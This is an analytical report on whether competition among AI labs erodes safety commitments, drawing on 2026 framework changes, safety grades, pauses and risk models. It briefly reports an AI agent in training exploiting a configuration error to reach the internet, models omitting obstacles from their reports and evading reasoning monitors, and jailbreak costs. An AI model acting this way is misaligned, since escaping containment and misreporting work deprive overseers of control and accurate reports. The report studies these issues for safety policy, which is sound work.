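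Kaplan's remark about competitors suggests that Anthropic expects to lose by being careful alone, at least when that means pausing, but the company's statement that the market agrees suggests that it expects to gain from being careful. Both expectations could be right for different precautions, since customers will pay for reliability but have little reason to pay for a pause.

Even where the market rewards safety, some companies may not join a race to the top. *Don't rely on a race to the top* calls this the "adoption problem" and distinguishes pressure to be safer from a guarantee that nobody acts unsafely. Market rewards that made four out of five companies safer would not answer the weakest-link charge.

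Labs could also agree among themselves to be careful. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that they could test each other's models, share news of incidents and agree to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. But American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on, and a joint pause could look like a plan to restrict output. Felstead argues that the fear of prosecution may deter labs even if it is unfounded. In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on which kinds of cooperation are allowed. Law can also help more directly. Felstead notes that the EU's AI Act raises the minimum standard for everyone at once by requiring developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report on them.

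### An experiment with paired players

Unlike the teams in the racing model, people don't calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a similar race for money. They put the players in pairs and asked each to act as a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

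The player who got further won a prize worth £2, and players who tied shared it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and this was multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

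At the highest maximum, two players who always chose unsafe would earn an average of about 14p each over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, compared with £1.18 each if they always chose safe.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play. Players in a 10% group, added later, chose the unsafe option 64.0% of the time, so people did respond somewhat when the risk was very low.

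Fernández Domingos and Han then explored the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose unsafe after their rival had just done so. In the main analysis, a rival's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player who had just played safe would choose unsafe next. Some of that increase may reflect pairs that were more reckless than others throughout. When the researchers allowed for differences between pairs, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

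The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, although the paper's title states it as a finding. After rounds in which both players chose safe, those further behind were more likely to choose unsafe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

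Even if these results were firmer, they would be weak evidence about companies. The players had at most £5 in bonuses at stake and two minutes for each decision, while a lab has billions of dollars at stake, months to decide, and lawyers and safety staff who may object. Each player also saw exactly what the rival had just done, which labs can seldom see.

The setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk. In an AI catastrophe, most of the victims would be outsiders, which could make a company more reckless than these players. Concern for its reputation, or for the victims, could make it more careful. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

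Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful. That would require a comparison group that developed the technology alone. The researchers acknowledge this and also warn that their exploratory results do not establish cause and effect. Han received funding from the Future of Life Institute, though the researchers openly report the predictions that failed.

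The experiment makes it more plausible that people match what a rival does. But players were also more likely to choose safe after a rival did, so companies that behaved like this could stay careful for a long time if they all started out careful.

### Three predictions about the labs

If competition is pulling careful labs down, the best safety frameworks should get weaker and move closer to the worst. A narrowing gap alone would not show this, because the gap would also narrow if careless labs improved, as they would in a race to the top, so it is better to track the best and worst labs separately. A decline among the best labs is a more important sign than a narrowing gap, because standards could also fall without converging. In the racing model, the leader stays safer than the follower as long as it keeps its lead.

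We would also expect labs to loosen their rules after their rivals do. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI expects Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy to affect what other companies do. GovAI worries that they will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but hopes they will copy the risk reports that Anthropic promised in the same document.

The order in which labs relax a rule is only partial evidence that they are copying each other, because a change of government or a new scientific finding could lead several labs to relax the same rule within a few months. Copying is a better explanation if a lab names its rivals as the reason, or if labs with close competitors relax their rules while others keep theirs.

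The racing model's last prediction is that labs that are behind will take more risk. Comparing leaders with laggards is a poor test because a shortage of money or staff could make a lab both slow and careless, and weaker models may need fewer safeguards. Following one lab as its position changes would be more informative. If it shortened its safety tests whenever it fell behind and restored them when it caught up, competition would be the likely cause. The racing model could not explain a lab cutting its safety tests while it was far ahead of everyone.

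## Has competition lowered the careful labs' standards?

The careful labs have weakened their promises to pause, and Anthropic cited its rivals as a reason. Their behaviour in 2026 is less consistent with a race to the bottom. OpenAI twice stopped some of its training and cancelled a release, even though it had loosened its written rules.

### Anthropic's promises, old and new

Anthropic keeps every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, so its changes are easier to date than any other lab's. PC Gamer quotes the original promise to pause, and GovAI traces the wording about competitors to 2023.

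| Date | Version | Promise about pausing | Exception or condition about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind | Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | No training or release of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
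| February 2026 | 3.0 | Delay in two situations only | Both situations depend on what rivals have |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too | Same two situations |

By 2025 the promise was fairly concrete. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force until the rewrite, committed the company to monitoring each model's capabilities during training. If a model became capable enough to need stronger security, Anthropic would "pause training" until the security was ready. If even stopgap measures could not protect an existing model, Anthropic would delete its weights. A footnote made the exception about rivals. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival was already creating the danger, Anthropic's own contribution would be small. The company promised that if it used the exception, it would admit how high the overall risk was and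 press the US government to regulate.

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the promises to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, but has not yet matched their precautions.

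Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues' racing model predicts that a careful leader will cut its precautions in that situation. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay covers the cases in which it would give up the least by delaying.

According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic now treats protecting a model's weights from theft by state-backed attackers as a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and it promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

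The later versions have restored a little. Anthropic (2026) lists the changes up to May. In April, the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, and then gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that advises on policy changes, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The statement about "strongly" considering a pause is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. None of this restores the old promise, because a company that says it would consider pausing can still decide not to.

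### Was competition the reason?

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite, and only some concern competition. Anthropic (2026) said that its danger thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that they are clearly safe, but passing doesn't prove that they are dangerous. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models are out by the time such trials finish. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that some of the safeguards it would need for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

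Vague thresholds should be redrawn, but their vagueness doesn't explain why Anthropic would stop promising to pause, since by its own account it had applied the safeguards anyway in doubtful cases. A security requirement that nobody can meet is a better reason, because a company that paused until it met the requirement would never resume. But whether it would be bad for Anthropic to stop depends on who would carry on, so even this technical reason relies partly on competition.

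Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals carried on, "has not yet arisen". So it weakened the promise because of what rivals might do later. This still counts as competitive pressure, since a leader in the racing model also reacts to what the follower could do. But it is weaker evidence than a response to something a rival had done. A company that wanted to drop an expensive promise for profit would also have an obvious reason to blame its rivals.

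On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it abolished that threshold. Crossing it would not have forced a pause, so the timing is less suspicious than it first looks. At that threshold, the old policy required only a level of security that Anthropic had introduced in May 2025 and a written case that the risks were acceptable; the more demanding requirements applied at higher thresholds. Abolishing the threshold did free Anthropic from its commitment to write the case, although it had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

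Standards can also slip without any mention of rivals, as an earlier change shows. In May 2025, the month it first activated the same security standard, Anthropic amended it so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders in general, only against less capable ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Perhaps it had found the original too hard to meet.

GovAI's analysts, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to play down how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They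 also value version 3.0's new public safety goals and its regular risk reports, which must explain why Anthropic went ahead despite the risks it found.

This is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it concedes most of what the critics say about its standards. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They add that a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, whereas a report of unacceptable risk will not get the same reaction. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. They argue that if only collective action will work, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

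Critics also dispute how much of the promise was conditional. One commenter in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that the old policy clearly read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have said so directly if it had meant its promises to depend on other companies. GovAI points to the footnote, which made every commitment conditional in principle, but agrees that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding. Both are right about the text. A reader who missed the footnote would have trusted Anthropic more than the policy justified, and Anthropic benefited from that trust.

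In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" He worries that Anthropic, the lab with the best grades, has now given every other lab a respectable argument for promising less.

### Did the other labs loosen their rules too?

Conditions about competitors are older than version 3.0, and the most careless labs did not introduce them. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly and to stay more protective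 than that developer.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both started with firmer language. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to continue developing a model only if the risk after safeguards was no worse than "high", the second-highest level. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, listed pausing development or release as one possible response if safeguards were not ready in time. Meta's framework of February 2025 promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold. But a model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a danger that other companies' models already posed might not count. xAI had made weaker commitments. It had dropped its draft's specific thresholds in August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found no link between the remaining ones and decisions about release.

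Anthropic, which outsiders grade highest, was the first of the three to adopt a broad exception, and the next two in the rankings adopted theirs within about six months. This order suggests that labs may be copying the leader rather than the worst lab, though it doesn't prove it, since all three faced the same rivals and the same change in American politics. It also makes the simplest version of the race to the bottom, in which the other labs follow a reckless company's example, less plausible. The reckless company may matter more because careful companies cite it as a threat.

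SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this "could enable collective weakening". Suppose each company promises that a new model will add no more than 10% to the risk that existing models pose. After ten releases, the total risk could be about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) its starting level, even though every company had kept its promise. A fixed limit on total risk would have stopped this process early on.

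Anthropic's new policy partly checks this. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with rivals, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision, and the company must admit when the absolute risk is high. This makes the weakening of its standards more visible to outsiders but doesn't limit it.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation. Outsiders can't tell a sensible correction from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes both, so it does better than most here.

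The law may also have given companies a reason to promise less. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, which makes existing promises more credible but ambitious ones riskier to write. This explanation is weaker for Anthropic, which covers its legal duties in a separate document.

Military work is a clearer case of convergence. According to the Future of Life Institute, between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military uses and began seeking defence partnerships, as xAI and Mistral already did. Competition for contracts is a plausible cause, although governments also wanted the technology. Anthropic still refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is one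 of the few cases in which a lab gave up identifiable business for a safety limit, though the limit was only partly about catastrophic risk.

### Did the grades converge?

If competition were pulling the careful labs down to the level of the careless ones, the careful labs' grades should have fallen toward those of the careless labs. Eight companies appear in both the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and its Summer 2026 edition.

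| Lab | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Letter grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | C+, unchanged |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C+ to C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C, unchanged |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D to D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D to D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | D-, unchanged |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | D to F |
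| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | D to F |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores widened from 1.69 to 2.19 points, and the standard deviation of all eight scores rose from 0.64 to 0.77. The top three labs lost an average of 0.04 points, while the other five lost an average of 0.24, even though Meta improved. OpenAI lost only 0.03 points, but that was enough to lower its grade to a C.

So the index shows no sign that labs are converging on the standards of the least careful one. It also doesn't show a race to the top, because only Meta improved overall. The best labs stayed about the same, while most of the others fell further behind.

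The scores may partly reflect stricter marking, since the reviewers may have expected more as the models became more dangerous. In risk assessment, seven of the eight labs kept the same grade or got a worse one. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+, and DeepSeek and Alibaba fell from D to F. Six of the seven reviewers in 2026 had also graded the previous edition, so the panel's taste is less likely to have changed completely. The institute also added two indicators about real-world harm, including military use, which makes the overall scores slightly less comparable between editions.

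An overall score can also hide a change in one important promise. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment between the two editions, yet the grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, presumably because the reviewers gave it credit for other parts of the new policy. The stable totals are therefore weak evidence for anyone who thinks the promise to pause matters more than the rest.

Seven months is a short time, and the later edition's evidence predates the break-ins that labs disclosed that summer and the pauses that followed.

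### Signs of a race to the top

The spread of safety frameworks is the best-known evidence for Anthropic's theory. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have published one since. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies also copied its filters against biological weapons. Governments in California, New York and the European Union have now begun to require such frameworks.

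Anthropic deserves some of the credit, but it wasn't the only influence. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledges that METR introduced the general idea. Many of the frameworks also followed the Seoul pledge of 2024. It's hard to say how many would exist if Anthropic had published nothing.

Under version 3.0, competition could also raise Anthropic's standards a little. If a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

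A more costly example is Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, the first version of a model that the Future of Life Institute said had an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic did not offer it to the general public. In June 2026 the company released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model on national security grounds. Restricting Mythos Preview cost Anthropic sales, at least for a while. But Anthropic did so when it had a capability that rivals had not yet shown, which is when restraint is easiest.

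### The pauses of 2026 and how they ended

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes the company's first known pause of the summer, which did not follow a break-in at another organisation. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work on hard problems for a long time. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

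The larger pauses came after the Hugging Face attack. In August, OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. By then OpenAI had concluded that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. It restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

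OpenAI stopped without waiting for its main rival, Anthropic. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic did pause some higher-risk training that month while it fixed its test environments, but it did not announce a general halt. A strong version of the incentive charge implies that no lab will stop while its closest competitor continues, but OpenAI did stop.

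The next pause began on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. It then had other agents look for ways out of its research systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some internet connection, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company described the restart in a blog post on 23 October.

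OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and says it will continue to do so until it has adequate safeguards. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the models practise on stored copies of web pages instead. This restriction is more impressive than the length of the pause, because it continues to burden OpenAI after the news coverage has ended. But it may not be enough. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research said in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

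In late September, OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This is stronger evidence of restraint than the training pauses, because OpenAI gave up a product over faults that customers might have tolerated.

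OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, on 17 November. The improvement in safety is hard to see from the company's own findings. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, OpenAI's report of the model's test results. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model released before it, on most tests of whether it does what people intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which is close to one of the faults OpenAI had cited for holding back GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

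Gray Swan's test of cheating is more favourable, since GPT-6.2 Astra did best on it. But a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better in tests than elsewhere. OpenAI also said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, which could reduce the danger even if the model had not improved. OpenAI had reason to be careful, because this was its first release to meet its "high" threshold for AI self-improvement.

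OpenAI was certainly thinking about competition. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. The release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. Neither fact shows that OpenAI released the model too early, and the work may simply have taken two months.

### Could the labs slow down together?

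The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, excluding the longer hold on the largest run. A lab that is several months ahead can lose 25 days and stay ahead, and even a lab in a close race may make up the time by working more efficiently afterwards. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether a lab would stop for the year or more that a hard safety problem might take to solve.

The pauses also followed serious public embarrassment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that Alabama had opened an investigation into OpenAI by early September. That was too late to explain the August pause, but the company could have expected trouble once it admitted the Hugging Face attack. A company under threat of lawsuits and regulation may find that pausing is good for business. If so, the pauses support the view that outside pressure can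 make caution commercially worthwhile, and are weaker evidence that the company would have been cautious without that pressure.

The companies mostly want any longer slowdown to be coordinated. By the time of the institute's July report, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. But the institute found that every such call depended on several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. None of the companies offered to stop first or said what would trigger or end a pause.

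Amodei went further on 12 September 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, companies coordinate the pace of development, and governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other labs. Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment for xAI. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry did not need a general slowdown, though he said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

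When Anthropic made a safety commitment about evaluators, OpenAI, its closest rival, promised within days to match it, which is a good example of a race to the top. The labs seem to copy each other's safety measures when these are fairly easy to adopt, like a published framework or an outside evaluator. When a measure could make them lose their position, as an open-ended pause could, they have instead copied each other's exceptions or waited for everyone to agree. Some recent decisions do break this pattern, such as OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

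### Are the labs that are behind less careful?

Competition appears at first sight to have lowered the careful labs' standards. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the leaders in capability and have the two highest safety grades, while the Chinese developers are months behind the best closed models and have some of the lowest grades. The racing model predicts this pattern.

Other explanations are possible. A strong lab may attract researchers who insist on safety work, or customers who demand it. Weaker models may also need fewer safeguards, but the Chinese models are now too capable for this to excuse the lack of a framework.

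Wealth explains little of the difference in the labs' safety scores. Google and Meta are much richer than Anthropic but score lower, and Alibaba is a far bigger business than Z.ai but scores almost the same. Some safety work is expensive, but a company doesn't need much money to write a whistleblowing policy or to say who has the authority to stop a release.

Meta also fits poorly with the theory that falling behind makes a company careless. It has been trying to catch up with the leaders, yet it was the only company whose overall score rose between the two editions, and it published a more detailed framework. xAI was also chasing the leaders, and its score fell by more than half a point. Both were under similar pressure to catch up, so the difference probably has more to do with how each company's management responded.

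## How much does one careful lab reduce the total risk?

Even if good management can keep a lab careful under pressure, how much one careful lab reduces the total risk depends on how the labs' risks combine.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that a group's protection is not always the sum of its members' efforts. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates this with a city's defences. In the weakest-link case, the city is only as safe as the lowest point of its wall, so its safety depends on the builder who did the least work. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, so its safety depends on the best builder.

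Misuse of AI resembles a weakest-link problem, because an attacker can pick whichever model is easiest to misuse. Protective research is closer to a best-shot problem, since one lab's discovery can help everyone. The chances of an accident, such as a lab losing control of its own system, roughly add up across labs because any of them can cause the disaster, so accidents fit neither case exactly.

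### Adding up the accidents

Suppose five labs have a 0.1%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 1% and 3% chance, respectively, of accidentally causing a catastrophe in a given year. These numbers are invented, and we assume the accidents are independent. The chance that no lab causes a catastrophe that year is 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 95.0%, so the total risk is about 5.0%.

| Change | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
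|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 40% |
| The best lab becomes perfect | 4.9% | 40% |
| The worst lab improves to 1% | 3.1% | 27% |
| Every lab matches the best one | 0.5% | 5% |

Making the best lab perfectly safe would hardly reduce the total risk, because that lab has so little risk left to remove. Its existing caution does matter, since the total would be 7.8%, nearly 3 percentage points higher, if it were as careless as the worst lab. But however careful the best lab becomes, it cannot offset the risk from the 3% lab.

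Shared causes, such as several labs' reliance on Irregular's test environments, would change the calculation of total risk. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, quotes a warning that agents built partly from the same components could have the same weaknesses. Among papers linking the two fields, the review found only six that dealt with the safety of many AI systems together.

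If the five labs' accidents overlapped completely, so that anything that caused an accident at one lab also caused one at every less careful lab, the total would be 3%, the worst lab's risk. Eliminating the best lab's risk would then leave the total unchanged, while cutting the worst lab's risk to 1% would cut the total to 1%. Overlap lowers the total here only because we held each lab's risk fixed. If we had instead overlooked a flaw shared by all five labs, with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would rise to about 6.0%. The best lab's risk would rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%, so its lead over the others would be much smaller than it looked.

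The total also depends on how capable each lab's models are. If the worst lab's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, its 3% drops out and the total falls to 2.1%. But the most careful lab may also have the most powerful models. If that raised its risk from 0.1% to 1%, the total would be 5.9%, and further precautions there would reduce the total much more than the table suggests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did worst in the British government's live-internet runs, so we shouldn't assume that the lab with the best policies has the lowest risk.

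### When every lab means well

Even if all five labs cared only about the common good, they could do harm through honest mistakes. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a step that any member of a group can take alone and that affects everyone. Publishing the weights of a powerful model is such a step. Each member estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

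If the step is harmful and each of *N* members has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the typical error in an estimate is as large as the harm. A single member would then go ahead about 16% of the time. With four members, at least one would go ahead about 50% of the time, and with five, about 58%.

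Suppose one of five labs is careful enough never to take the harmful step. The chance that at least one lab takes it falls from 58% to 50%, because any of the other four could still get it wrong. If all five instead held a vote and obeyed the result, they would take the step only about 3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues recommend voting when members of a group can communicate, or deferring to a law or institution that already makes such decisions. They mention the American microbiologists who stopped recombinant DNA research in 1974 until a conference could agree on safety rules.

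A vote among AI labs would have its own bias. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who judged a technology too dangerous may have stopped developing it, so a vote limited to those who can build it excludes some of the people most opposed. A single lab can also spoil a good plan, for example by ending a coordinated pause that it wrongly thought harmful.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support so much deference. It relies partly on Bostrom and colleagues' admission that much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, though they add that we may remember the successes better. The objection is reasonable for new ideas in general, but it does little to reassure us about a mistake that nobody can reverse.

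### Attackers can change models

When one model refuses to help, an attacker can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race between the attacker giving up, attracting the attention of security staff, and finding a model weak enough to break. At the costs FAR.AI calculated, an attacker who could use any of the four models it tested would choose Grok and pay $58. If xAI matched the leaders, the attacker could switch to Gemini for $278. Google would have to improve too before the attacker had to break one of the leaders' models. FAR.AI says a person could find the ingredients for some of the attacks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine.

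The danger also differs by subject. Attacking Grok in cyber alone cost $24. FAR.AI says the $58 attack on Grok obtained harmful information in every area it tested. But *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, makes an exception for biological risk. If that exception is correct, closed models are better protected against the worst kind of misuse than the headline price suggests.

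Safeguards at two labs still do some good when a third is weak. Not every attacker compares products, and some will start with the best-known one. The Cognitive Revolution mentions the jihadist group Boko Haram consulting ChatGPT. Each failed attempt also gives a company a chance to spot the attacker and close the account, but the attacker can still open an account elsewhere unless companies share what they learn.

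Once the weights of a comparable model are public, an attacker no longer needs an account. UK AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models on cyber tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but it complied after the testers asked again a few times. A long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

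### How long does a capability lead last?

Defenders of the careful labs can reply that a weakly protected model is dangerous only if it is capable enough. If an attack needs capabilities that only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have, their safeguards protect everyone, and it doesn't matter how easily someone could bypass the safeguards on a less capable model.

Recent estimates suggest that open-weight models reach a given level of ability a few months after closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the time since a public closed model first matched or beat an open model's score on a general index of capability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.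 These figures count only public releases, so the gap would be larger if they included models that labs were still using privately.

The lag in cyber skills appears to be somewhat longer. UK AISI estimated in the summer that it was four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data insight from the research organisation Epoch AI, bases that figure on a comparison of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier. UK AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other skills from its cyber tests, so neither estimate settles how far open models lag in biology.

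The gap could also widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months, up from three to six, because the US has tightened chip controls and closed labs are making distillation harder. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depended on it.

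So the reply is right about the newest capabilities, but only for a limited time. Suppose a closed model gains the ability to help with a certain attack in January, and an open model catches up five months later. Until June, an attacker has to defeat the closed model's safeguards. After that, anyone can download a model with the same ability, and the careful lab's safeguards protect much less. UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. As with Z.ai's two-week delay, though, that time helps more against cyberattacks than against biological weapons.

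The reply also doesn't address the risk from a closed model that is capable enough for an attack and badly protected. The Google and xAI models whose protections FAR.AI broke were flagships. Once open models are good enough for a particular attack, they remain so even if the best closed models extend their lead.

### Research that one lab can do for everyone

A careful lab can do more about other labs' risks through research. If it finds an inexpensive way to stop models from helping with biological weapons, every developer can benefit, even if the others found nothing.

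Each lab would rather someone else paid for safety research. Suppose a piece of research costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five labs. It is worth 20 in total, but no lab would gain by paying for it alone. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this general problem in experiments with people. As theory predicted, players left the work to others most often in best-shot games and least often in weakest-link games. A lab that cares about safety for its own sake might do research that its rivals would all have left to someone else.

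One good lab may be enough to discover a defence, but protection against misuse still depends on the least careful labs using it. The weaker models in FAR.AI's test lacked defences that other companies were already running.

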